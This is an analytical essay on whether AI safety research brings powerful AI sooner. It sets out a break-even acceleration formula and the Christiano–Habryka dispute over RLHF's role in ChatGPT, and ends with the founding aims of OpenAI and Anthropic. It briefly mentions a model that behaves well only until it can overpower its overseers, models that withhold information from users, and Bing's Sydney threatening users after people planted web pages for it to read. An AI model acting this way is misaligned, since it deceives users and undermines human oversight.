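# Models in which AI safety research speeds up AI progress

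## How safety work can change the date on which powerful AI arrives

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It is the largest part of AI safety research, which also includes work such as testing models for dangerous abilities. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, whatever people use them for. Writers on AI risk commonly picture alignment and capability research as a race. The arrival date is when AI becomes capable enough that an alignment failure could be catastrophic. Capability research brings that date closer, and alignment research has to be far enough along by then.

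Many models of AI risk assume that safety research and AI progress advance independently, which is at best an approximation. A method that makes a model do what its users want also makes it a better product, and better products earn money that pays for larger models. If this feedback is strong enough, a discovery in alignment could bring powerful AI forward so much that the world is less prepared when it arrives than it would have been without the discovery. Judging whether the feedback is ever that strong requires some way to weigh the months lost against the knowledge gained.

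### The safety range and the capability frontier

Joe Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025) offers a toy model with one AI developer and a single scale for the power of AI systems. The developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far. Its safety range extends up to the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. The developer avoids disaster as long as the frontier stays inside the range. Safety progress widens the range. Risk evaluation, such as forecasts and tests for dangerous capabilities, shows where the range ends and where the next step in development would land. Capability restraint is the ability to stop or redirect development when that step would fall outside the safety range.

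Carlsmith's analogy is an expedition into a dark cave, parts of which are covered in a slime that releases poison gas when touched. A heat lamp melts the slime harmlessly, and a weak flashlight shows roughly where it is. The explorers also need the patience to wait for the slime to melt before walking on. Carlsmith acknowledges that this is a simplification, since capability has many dimensions, safety comes in degrees, and building a system differs from releasing it. When there are several developers, one cautious company can stay within the range of capabilities it can handle safely while a rival goes beyond what it can handle.

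*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) restates the model so that technical safety research advances the safety range and frontier AI research advances the capability frontier. On a strict reading, this makes the arrival of powerful AI exogenous, meaning that its date does not depend on safety work. The date can still be uncertain, and a model may assign a probability to each year, but alignment research does not change those probabilities. An extra unit of safety research then widens the safety range without moving the frontier, so at worst it has no effect.

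If safety work can change the date on which powerful AI arrives, that date is endogenous to the model. The value of a piece of safety research then depends on both the knowledge it adds and how much sooner it makes powerful AI arrive. The harm from losing that time can outweigh the benefit of the knowledge.

How safety progress affects the arrival date of powerful AI depends on capability restraint. A developer with perfect restraint and perfect risk evaluation never leaves the safety range, so it advances only as that range widens. Safety progress then sets the pace of development without causing harm. A developer with no restraint advances regardless of the range, so safety progress can change its dates only by making capability research more productive or better funded. Real companies presumably fall somewhere between these cases. They hold back to some extent, based on imperfect evidence,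 so a modest advance in safety can prompt a larger advance in capability than it has made safe.

### Three routes to an earlier date

The most direct way safety work can speed up AI progress is capability spillover, the gain in general capability that the work causes as a side effect. For example, a technique that makes a language model more truthful also makes it better at answering questions. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls such gains "capabilities externalities" and gives truthfulness and the modelling of users' preferences about tasks as examples. It recommends that researchers report the effect on general capability beside the safety result, and show that they have improved the balance between the two.

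The second route is the investment channel, in which safety work, or a reputation for safety, attracts money that then pays for capability research. A company might raise a billion dollars because investors trust it to build AI carefully, then spend most of it on training larger models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a laboratory's computing power, includes figures for Anthropic, where safety took about 6 percent of research compute in one week of 2026. The company describes its compute as a single pool that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. If new money is divided in the same proportions, very little of it reaches safety research, but an average does not show how the next dollar will be spent.

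The effect of extra money on the arrival date is much less certain. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, discusses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training models on people's judgements of their output. RLHF's effect on the pace of AI is still disputed. One commenter on the essay guessed that a rise of 2 to 5 percent in total AI investment could bring artificial general intelligence forward by one to two weeks.

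Through the deployment channel, safety work makes a system acceptable to release, so its developer releases it earlier or in a riskier form. A hospital that has refused a diagnostic tool because of its unpredictable errors may buy the tool once the developer has the errors under control. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the use of AI lags decades behind invention in a broad set of domains, and safety is a major reason. Its example is a sepsis prediction tool from the company Epic that looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. *Want to win the AGI race?* makes a similar argument about the most powerful systems. Society will not accept a system with, for example, a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity, so the ability to align such a system could well be the "binding constraint" on deploying it. The essay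 presents this as a reason for ambitious developers to fund alignment research, but it also implies that alignment research could speed those developers up.

Safety work that lets developers release a model earlier affects the arrival date only indirectly, by bringing in revenue sooner to pay for the next model, but it can affect danger immediately. *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a "ditch of danger": nobody has much incentive to deploy a badly aligned system, but there is a huge incentive to deploy a somewhat better aligned one that does many useful things and is still not trustworthy.

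The channels overlap because revenue from an early release also shows up as investment, so adding the three effects together can count the same money twice.

### The break-even acceleration

Hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. The cumulative hazard *H* is the hazard added up over time, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*). An *H* of 0.29 means a probability of about 25 percent, and an *H* of 1.39 means about 75 percent.

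Let *S* be the stock of safety knowledge, and suppose that the hazard remaining at a given level of capability is proportional to exp(−*S*). Gan uses the same form. The size of a discovery then depends on the proportion of the hazard it removes. Adding 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, to *S* halves the hazard, whatever its initial size.

Suppose next that knowledge grows by *s* per year in the ordinary course of things, from a present stock of *S*₀, and that arrival is *T* years away. The stock on arrival will be *S*₀ + *sT*. Now somebody carries out a project that adds *d* to the stock and also brings arrival forward by *a* years. Only *T* − *a* years of ordinary progress remain, so the stock on arrival becomes

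*S*₀ + *s*(*T* − *a*) + *d*.

The project has changed it by *d* − *sa*. It lowers the hazard on arrival only if

*d* > *s* × *a*.

The break-even acceleration, at which the harm from lost time equals the benefit of the safety work, is therefore *d*/*s*. It doesn't depend on *T* or *S*₀, so two people who disagree about whether powerful AI is three years away or thirty can still agree on whether a project passes, provided they agree on *d*, *s* and *a*.

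For illustration, suppose *s* = 0.5, so that a year of ordinary safety progress removes 39 percent of the remaining hazard, and *d* = 0.02, so that the project removes 2 percent, which would be a good result for one team. The break-even acceleration is then 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 years, or about two weeks.

| Acceleration | Net change in knowledge on arrival | Change in hazard on arrival |
|---|---|---|
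| none | +0.020 | −2.0% |
| one week | +0.010 | −1.0% |
| two weeks | about 0 | about 0 |
| one month | −0.022 | +2.2% |
| three months | −0.105 | +11% |

The condition is equivalent to *d*/*a* > *s*, which means that a project has to yield more knowledge per year of acceleration than the world gains in an ordinary year. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* asks researchers to improve the "balance" between safety and capability, and this condition gives that balance a definite threshold. The better safety research is already going, the less acceleration a project can cause and still meet the condition. The limit of two weeks falls to one week if *s* = 1 and rises to nearly five months if *s* = 0.05, a field close to stagnation, because the lost months would have added little knowledge.

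### From one project to a whole field

The same accounting applies to a kind of research or to the whole field. Suppose that each unit of knowledge it adds brings arrival forward by *k* years. An extra amount *D* of knowledge then brings arrival forward by *kD* years, which eliminates *skD* of ordinary progress and leaves a net gain of *D*(1 − *sk*). An analyst who has estimated the value of more research by assuming that research doesn't affect the arrival date can, for modest amounts of research, correct the estimate by multiplying it by (1 − *sk*).

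With *s* held at the illustrative 0.5, a *k* of 0.2 gives a multiplier of 0.9, so treating arrival as exogenous is a tolerable simplification. Research loses half its value at *k* = 1 and all of it at *k* = 2. Above *k* = 2, *sk* exceeds 1 and more research does harm. The multiplier can change the choice between research programmes well before it turns negative. For example, a programme with a *k* of 1.6 that yields twice as much knowledge per dollar as one with a *k* of 0.2 is worth less than half as much.

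The formula assumes that the knowledge lost to acceleration, which researchers would have gained in the last stretch before the original date, would not itself have sped up AI. This is reasonable if discoveries take a year or two to reach products, but it may not hold. If all safety knowledge, ordinary and extra, brought arrival closer immediately and at the same rate, losing some ordinary work would push the date back a little. The multiplier would then be 1/(1 + *sk*), which shrinks as *k* grows but never becomes negative. So extra research does harm on balance only if it accelerates AI considerably more than the ordinary work it displaces.

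### Counterfactual acceleration

The *a* in the formula is the counterfactual acceleration, meaning how much earlier AI arrives than it would have without the safety work, after allowing for others who would have done the same thing later. If a project produces a gross speed-up of *g* years, and a fraction *c* of that would have happened anyway, then *a* = (1 − *c*)*g*. In the running example, the tolerable gross speed-up is two weeks if *c* is zero, about four weeks if *c* is one half, and nearly five months if *c* is nine tenths.

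Estimates of *c* are hard to check, and people who want to do a piece of work have a motive to set them high. One safeguard is to apply the same reasoning to the work's benefits. A critic in the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, its benefits would have come anyway too, so the work was roughly neutral. The reply was that doing something sooner, and differently, matters. Both points fit the formula. If half of the knowledge *d* would have existed by the arrival date without the project, *d* falls by half and the break-even gross speed-up returns to two weeks.

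The value of *c* also depends on who counts as "others". For a single researcher, they include colleagues in alignment who would have had the same idea. For the field as a whole, they include only people outside it, so *c* is smaller for the field than for most of its members. In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), the AI company Conjecture makes the related complaint that the accelerations would quickly add up if every alignment researcher dismissed their own contribution as inevitable.

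Conjecture also argues that small early steps have large effects later, because progress looks exponential for a long while. This is true of capability but misleading about arrival dates. Suppose capability doubles every year and a discovery raises it by 10 percent. The difference in capability with and without the discovery grows without limit, but powerful AI arrives only about seven weeks sooner, or less if others would have made the discovery in the meantime. An early step can move the date further only if it changes the rate of growth, for instance by drawing in investors who would otherwise have stayed away.

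### What the formula leaves out

In the formula, all knowledge is interchangeable, so a good enough project can always make up for lost months. Some research may not work that way because it needs serial time, which is calendar time for steps that must happen in sequence and that extra people cannot speed up. If alignment depends on a long chain of such steps and the schedule has no slack, even a small acceleration may be fatal, however large *d* is.

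The formula also holds developers' behaviour fixed. Risk compensation (taking more risk because an activity has become safer) would offset part of *d*, and rivals who sped up in response would add to *a*. How strongly developers react depends on what each stands to lose. Carlsmith notes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that two rivals may each prefer to go slowly as long as the other does, because rushing adds so much risk of catastrophe. Safety progress that makes rushing less dangerous weakens that reason for going slowly.

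There is also danger during the wait. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the step hazard of training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, from the state hazard of having a model of a given capability in use, which accumulates month by month. Earlier arrival shortens the wait and so avoids some of the state hazard. If waiting adds *w* per year to the cumulative hazard, and arrival itself carries *H*, the condition becomes *d* > (*s* − *w*/*H*) × *a*. With *w* = 0.01 and *H* = 0.2, again only for illustration, the break-even acceleration rises from about 15 days to about 16, so waiting has to be quite dangerous relative to arrival before it changes the answer.

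The assumption that *s* is constant may be the most doubtful simplification. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons why alignment research might depend on frontier progress: stronger systems give researchers more relevant things to study, and at some point the systems can do alignment research themselves. Safety knowledge could then grow fastest near the end, during the takeoff period, defined in the economic models of 2026 as the months between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that beats top experts in every field. In the baseline of Gan's model, knowledge grows by about 1.03 per year during that period, roughly twice the illustrative rate above.

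If *s* varies, how much harm acceleration does depends on which months it removes. Suppose *s* is 0.5 today and 2 in the takeoff period. A project that shortens the present phase but not the takeoff period still has a break-even acceleration of two weeks. For a project that shortens the takeoff period, the figure is less than four days. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development runs twice as fast, the systems at each level of capability are available for safety research for only half as long before stronger ones replace them. Automated safety research may also not keep up with automated capability research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure. Carlsmith notes that the time available would still matter if AIs took over alignment research.

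## How much reinforcement learning from human feedback sped up AI

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the example that both sides cite first when they argue about whether safety work brings powerful AI closer. Alignment researchers developed the method to help with alignment. OpenAI then used it to train ChatGPT, the chatbot whose release on 30 November 2022 set off a commercial race. In the argument that followed, Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, pressed each other to give numerical estimates, and both did.

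### How the method works

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the well-rewarded actions more likely. Somebody has to specify what earns a reward, which is easy for a video game with a score but very hard for a task such as writing a helpful answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead learns the reward from people's judgements.

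To apply RLHF, a developer starts with a language model that has learned to predict text from the internet. The model continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions. The developer then takes four steps.

1. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning, or imitation learning.
2. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people rank them from best to worst.
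3. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts the rankings.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model.

The third step rests on an assumption about how scores relate to choices. If answers A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

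If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73 percent chance, and a two-point lead gives it an 88 percent chance. Chess ratings work in much the same way. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

In the fourth step, the developer also subtracts a penalty if the model drifts too far from its supervised version. Without the penalty, the model tends to produce odd answers that the reward model scores too highly. The procedure is attractive because people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written.

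### Why alignment researchers built it

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tested learning from human feedback on Atari games and simulated robots, without the initial demonstrations. A contractor watched two clips of the program's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the better one, which took three to five seconds. People judged less than 1 percent of what the program did. The program learned most of the standard tasks from between fifteen minutes and five hours of this feedback, without access to the true score. A simulated robot also learned to do a backflip, which nobody had a good formula for scoring, from about an hour of feedback.

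The researchers, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, gave misalignment as a reason for the work. A program that optimises a simple stand-in for what people want may score well and still do the wrong thing. They wrote that being able to communicate the real objective would be "a significant step towards addressing these concerns".

Christiano expected plain RLHF to fail for sufficiently capable systems, because people cannot reliably judge the consequences of complicated actions. He was interested in more elaborate schemes in which AI systems help people judge those actions, such as debate, where two systems argue in front of a human. All these schemes involve learning from expensive human evaluations, and before 2017 most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought this was impractical. He wanted RLHF to show that it could be done, so that people would start working on the harder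 problems.

Language models were the obvious next domain, but applying RLHF to them took longer than Christiano had planned. A prototype in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving started a team at OpenAI that completed its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano later took over the team, which refined the method until it seemed ready for commercial use. He left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

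### What the InstructGPT experiment found

The commercial version was InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a joint project of OpenAI's alignment team. The team started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in three sizes: 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. They also ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. The reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts, all from OpenAI's customers.

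The contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the largest GPT-3 model 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. They even preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model to those of the largest GPT-3 model, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. The final reinforcement learning run took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used for the original training of GPT-3.

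Ouyang and colleagues concluded from these figures that spending more on aligning existing language models was "more cost-effective than training larger models", at least for their customers' tasks. This implies that alignment work can improve a product.

It is less clear whether RLHF also made the model more capable. It at first made GPT-3 worse on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Mixing some of the original text prediction back into the training recovered most of the loss. On tasks where the answer had to come from a given text, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21 percent against 41 percent). It also followed harmful instructions more faithfully, and produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be as biased as possible. These results suggest that RLHF brought out abilities the model already had. If so, it would have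 sped up AI progress mostly through investment and deployment, with little direct effect on capability.

The experiment also bears on whether RLHF was needed at all. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a version of GPT-3 with only supervised fine-tuning about 73 percent of the time. That is a large margin, but the comparison is not quite fair to supervised training, because the supervised model learned only from the 13,000 demonstrations, while InstructGPT also learned from the rankings. A company without RLHF could have spent the same money on more and better demonstrations.

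### Christiano's defence

Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after the release of ChatGPT. He argues that the research was beneficial because fields usually make progress by solving real problems one at a time. If nobody has implemented RLHF, it is hard to interest people in a speculative failure of it or to find out whether the failure is real. Debate and similar proposals use the same technical ingredients as RLHF. Building them also gives alignment researchers practice in turning theory into working systems, which they would lack if they avoided everything commercially useful.

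His first argument about the downsides is that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line", because imitation learning worked nearly as well and cruder tricks could fix many of the obvious problems. RLHF would matter more as models improved, but he says plenty of people would have had a reason to develop it by then. In his account, alignment researchers developed RLHF before it was commercially important, and somebody else would have done so once it was.

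Christiano's second argument is that safety researchers should account for only a small part of AI progress by accident, because they are a small fraction of the people working on AI, they are not trying to speed it up, and each additional person contributes less when many people work on the same thing. This is a sensible starting assumption, but it is weak evidence about RLHF in particular, which people discuss precisely because it looks like the exception. Christiano grants that the details of a case can overturn the assumption.

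He also guesses that his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 probably put him among the 100 people who accelerated AI most, but not among the top ten. He estimates that it accounted for a few tenths of a percent of progress over the period and brought the arrival date forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days.

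A third argument is about what he calls an overhang, a gap between what AI systems can do and what people realise they can do. Without RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer, and progress would have been slower at first and more abrupt afterwards. He would rather the first transformative systems cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because progress has more room to speed up suddenly when spending is still low. He also thinks that most of the effective safety work will happen when researchers have systems close to the dangerous level. He estimates that together these effects cancel most of the benefit of slowing down by avoiding RLHF.

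Christiano wants each project to improve RLHF to come with an argument that it addresses an important failure, and he denies that such work is automatically alignment work or automatically good. His examples include training models to answer correctly where human judges can't easily check the answer, and studying cases in which a model appears to have information that it doesn't give its users. He also wants researchers to deliberately build small examples of failures that might one day be catastrophic, such as a model that behaves well only until it can overpower its overseers.

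### From ten billion dollars to a number of weeks

Habryka replied that he was "very confused" by the claim about the bottom line so soon after ChatGPT. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He guessed that this was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capability research and attributed most of it to RLHF.

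Christiano called the figure unreasonable. If one product was responsible for $10 billion, he asked, how much was left for the existence of OpenAI, the transformer (the network design behind modern language models), Google's decisions and the availability of good chips? Crediting each of these causes with an effect that large would add up to far more than actually happened.

Habryka estimated ChatGPT's effect on AI investment in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, with about $100 billion in new companies and the rest inside large firms such as Google and Microsoft. He thought the total might vary by half from year to year, and that about half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on whether particular products took off. ChatGPT would have to account for 8 to 20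 percent of this amount to be responsible for $10 billion, a share that seemed about right to him for the biggest AI product in years.

Another commenter thought the totals were far too high. If four large companies each spent $50 billion, with two thirds going to equipment, each would still be paying about 55,000 people to work on AI. The commenter guessed that the large companies together spent closer to $50 billion. Habryka had guessed the $10 billion first and worked backwards to the share, so with a smaller total, the same $10 billion would be a larger percentage increase. It would also be harder to defend, because with a total of only $50 billion, Habryka's method would attribute $12.5 billion to products, and ChatGPT would have to account for 80 percent of that.

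Christiano changed his mind about the disagreement when he saw how small $10 billion was beside Habryka's totals, since he had been thinking of a much narrower definition of AI investment. Ten billion out of $200 billion to $500 billion is a rise of 2 to 5 percent, and he was "probably happy to agree" to that. He also corrected his own objection in Habryka's favour. The variances of independent causes add up, and variances are squares, so if investment typically varies by $100 billion, there can be 100 separate causes worth $10 billion each.

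Christiano then estimated that a 2 to 5 percent rise in total investment might bring artificial general intelligence forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. He put the overall effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. He made clear that these time estimates were guesses.

Habryka replied that the new money was worse than average because much of it would go directly towards general AI. He guessed that this made each dollar three to five times as effective at shortening the time left, which turns one to two weeks into three to ten. His estimate rose to 8 to 16 weeks when he included a smaller chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies. He also worried that Microsoft and Google would be less careful than the companies already in the lead and would make regulation harder. A commenter replied that large incumbents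 often welcome regulation because smaller competitors find it harder to afford.

Habryka and Christiano at first seemed to disagree by orders of magnitude, but their estimates ended up within a factor of about four to eight of each other. Both ranges are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka gave RLHF at least half the credit for ChatGPT's impact. Christiano thought the effect would have been "very similar" if OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on good examples of dialogue instead. If Christiano is right, RLHF's share of the one to four weeks is closer to days.

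### Would supervised training have done as well?

OpenAI's products provide a rough test. It released a model called text-davinci-002 in early 2022 and its successor, text-davinci-003, a few days before ChatGPT. OpenAI trained 002 with supervised fine-tuning on the model outputs that human reviewers rated highest, and 003 with the full RLHF procedure, which uses reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement from 002 to 003. But one commenter found that 002 did poorly in a few informal Turing tests, and thought ChatGPT was much better at conversation on the day it came out.

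There are two problems with using this pair as evidence. OpenAI may have changed other things between the models, including the data, so the difference may be due to something besides reinforcement learning. OpenAI also used human feedback to train 002. People graded its outputs and it learned to imitate the best of them, which one participant in the thread considered a form of reinforcement learning. If that is correct, the comparison shows only that the particular algorithm in step four made a modest difference, not how well a company would have done without human ratings.

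Christiano thought ChatGPT's packaging mattered more than RLHF. ChatGPT was an easily accessible conversational assistant for the general public, while the earlier models were mainly for software developers. Most people had not noticed how good GPT-3 already was, or how far language models had come since. OpenAI had sold instruction-following models for much of 2022 without a similar response, which supports his view. But ChatGPT combined a new interface with RLHF, so its success cannot show which of the two the public was responding to.

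Average answer quality may also be the wrong thing to compare. A commenter suggested that RLHF is only a little better than supervised training at producing good responses but considerably better at preventing bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely based on the bad ones. Habryka similarly argued that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their makers could not stop them from saying offensive or controversial things. Christiano replied that they had failed because the underlying models were much weaker.

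In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine Bing. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened some users and declared its love to others. Habryka called it "economically unviable" and relied on another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. On this reading, Sydney seemed to show that without RLHF, companies would have had a product that nobody would have built a business on.

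This reading now looks doubtful. One commenter pointed out that Sydney repeated itself in a way that 002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither of those had full RLHF either, so poor supervised training may have been to blame. Sydney could also search the web, and some users planted pages for it to find. Microsoft confirmed in March that Sydney had been running on an early version of GPT-4, a different model from the one behind ChatGPT. Microsoft had also responded to the threats within days by limiting conversations to five exchanges, the kind of crude fix Christiano had in mind, and kept Bing's chatbot on the market.

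Supervised training alone would probably have produced a chatbot good enough to impress the public. It is harder to say whether OpenAI would have dared to release it to everyone in November 2022, and Habryka's position is stronger on this question. RLHF may have mattered more to the decision to release than to the quality of a typical answer.

### Would others have done it anyway?

Christiano also argued in his defence that somebody else would have developed RLHF. He noted that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning, would have moved to language models after GPT-3 anyway and done "this or something else equally good". Habryka was not convinced, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away if somebody had argued forcefully that RLHF was removing a commercial obstacle. He wanted examples of RLHF teams at organisations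 independent of Christiano's circle. The only team he could name outside OpenAI was at Anthropic, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

Habryka had overlooked DeepMind, which described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022. But Irving had moved to DeepMind by then and worked on Sparrow, so it hardly counts as an independent discovery. Other companies also had more time than Habryka stated. He wrote that a year and a half passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, but it was about two and a half years. No company without ties to the original group produced a comparable system in that time, which is fair evidence that RLHF was less inevitable than it looked afterwards.

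Three weeks after Christiano's essay, Conjecture disputed the same defence on economic grounds. Conjecture argued that markets are nearly efficient only when many well-informed people compete to exploit every opportunity. Few researchers were working at the frontier of machine learning, and before ChatGPT they were under little commercial pressure, so an idea that seemed obvious to its inventors could have gone unused for years. Conjecture's example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. For a few years, hardly anyone knew of it outside a small group playing with the text game AI Dungeon. Once it became public, laboratories began to train models to write out their reasoning.

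The example also counts against the overhang argument. If closing an overhang means finding out what existing models can do, it is hard to distinguish from ordinary capability research, and later developers will build on the findings. Conjecture also objects to the incentives. Capability work brings money and prestige, and any one group can go ahead without asking the others, so people will too easily find reasons to believe that advancing capabilities helps alignment. Conjecture therefore argues that such work requires an overwhelming case.

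In the comments, an alignment researcher who had worked at DeepMind objected that Conjecture had never put numbers into its model. The essay's graph showed a "small" early advance that was worth a third to a half of the time remaining. The researcher added that compounding does not increase the time an early advance saves. A co-author answered with the example of a $2 billion investment growing at 20 percent a year, which becomes far larger after a decade. It would reach about $12 billion, but if the field starts with $200 billion and grows at the same rate, the extra money remains 1 percent of the total and keeps the field about 20 days ahead.

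Conjecture's argument about the efficiency of markets, which implies that others would have taken longer to do RLHF, is stronger than its argument about compounding. But as Christiano replied to his critics, if doing things sooner matters, it matters for the benefits as well as the harm. The head start that RLHF gave alignment research was therefore only as long as others would have taken to do it, whether that was a short time, as a defender might argue, or years, as a critic might.

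It is doubtful how much alignment research gained from the head start. Christiano had expected debate and related methods to start working on fairly small language models, but he underestimated the size needed by a factor of about 100, and most of the follow-up work did not succeed with GPT-3. Researchers could therefore have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on ideas that succeeded at a smaller scale. Christiano considered this the most persuasive argument against the value of his early work.

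### Reasoning models and the spending of 2026

The 2023 exchange was almost entirely about money. Since late 2024, reinforcement learning has become more directly important to capability, because AI companies have used it to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. This appears to weaken Christiano's claim that RLHF did not seem to increase the capabilities most relevant to risk and acted only indirectly, by making AI more useful.

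Reasoning models learn mostly from problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, rather than from the human comparisons used in RLHF. But training them requires the engineering for running reinforcement learning on very large language models, and alignment researchers built some of the first of it for RLHF. Without RLHF, companies would have had to develop this engineering later. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model about four months after OpenAI's first, but years of RLHF had already spread the tools and experience by then, so the short gap does not show how long the work would have taken from scratch.

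Direct preference optimisation also favours Christiano. Researchers at Stanford published the method in 2023, and Meta used it for its Llama 3 models in 2024. It trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Step four was evidently replaceable, but the human comparisons may not have been, since Meta chose to keep them.

According to figures Fortune reported in October 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion in capital spending for the year, well above Habryka's highest guess for the whole world in 2023. Spending would be just as high if ChatGPT had merely started a boom that was coming anyway, so the figure doesn't prove that ChatGPT had a far larger effect than $10 billion. The effect depends on how much earlier the boom began. Christiano had made this point when he proposed asking how many dollars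 had moved forward in time, and how far.

He thought that the public would otherwise have taken notice of language models when GPT-4 was released on 14 March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If he was right, and all later investment would have followed the same path 15 weeks late, powerful AI would have arrived at most 15 weeks later. The delay would probably have been shorter, since some advances in research and chip technology did not depend on that investment. The 15-week limit is close to the top of Habryka's range. It does not hold if GPT-4 would have made a smaller impression without ChatGPT before it, or if OpenAI would have released GPT-4 later.

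### Applying the break-even formula

The break-even test compares the knowledge a project adds with *s* × *a*, the ordinary safety progress lost to acceleration. With the illustrative value *s* = 0.5, Christiano's one to four weeks of acceleration would mean losing 0.01 to 0.04 units of knowledge. RLHF would have had to remove 1 to 4 percent of the remaining hazard to offset that loss.

Nobody in the exchange estimated how much RLHF contributed to safety, so it helps to restate the condition in terms that are easier to judge. Suppose that others would have developed RLHF two years later, and that having it early raised the pace of safety research by some percentage during that time. If *s* is the same in all periods, it cancels out, and the percentage needed to meet the condition is the acceleration divided by the head start.

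| Acceleration | Hazard RLHF must remove (*s* = 0.5) | Required rise in the pace of safety research over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.0% | 1% |
| 4 weeks | 3.8% | 4% |
| 8 weeks | 7.4% | 8% |
| 16 weeks | 14% | 15% |

These rows attribute the whole effect of ChatGPT to RLHF. If RLHF's share was only half, Habryka's minimum, his figure of 8 to 16 weeks becomes 4 to 8 weeks, and the required rise falls to between 4 and 8 percent. That seems a modest requirement for a method that gave alignment researchers their first realistic models to study, even given Christiano's admission about the follow-up work.

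The result depends heavily on which weeks were lost. Christiano argued that waking the public up a week earlier did little harm, because people did so little work to reduce the risk in a typical week of 2018. If *s* was only 0.05 in the period that ChatGPT cut short, even 16 lost weeks would amount to less than 0.02 units. But if the lost weeks come out of the takeoff period, when *s* might be 2, the loss per week is four times that in the table. To offset Habryka's four to eight weeks, RLHF would then need to have raised the pace of safety research by 15 to 31 percent for two years, which is much harder to believe.

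## Laboratories founded for safety and the investment they attract

OpenAI (founded in 2015) and Anthropic (founded in 2021) both began with a promise to make AI safe, and they are now among the companies that have raised the most money for AI. They are the largest cases of the investment channel. If their stated purpose attracted money that would not otherwise have gone into AI, it probably brought powerful AI sooner.

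### What the founders wrote about racing

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". That December the two men and a group of researchers announced OpenAI as a non-profit. They wrote that human-level AI could do great damage if people built or used it wrongly, and that the world would need a leading research institution able to "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". To be a leading institution, OpenAI would have to compete at the frontier from the start.

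In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence would become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building such a system first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI also argued that advocacy alone would not be enough, and that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities".

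Anthropic's founders, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI to start the company. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, a March 2023 essay, Anthropic argued that many of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. If so, somebody has to build large models for safety researchers to study. Anthropic acknowledged that research done for the sake of safety could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. But it thought too much caution was also dangerous, because the most careful researchers would then be studying systems far behind the frontier.

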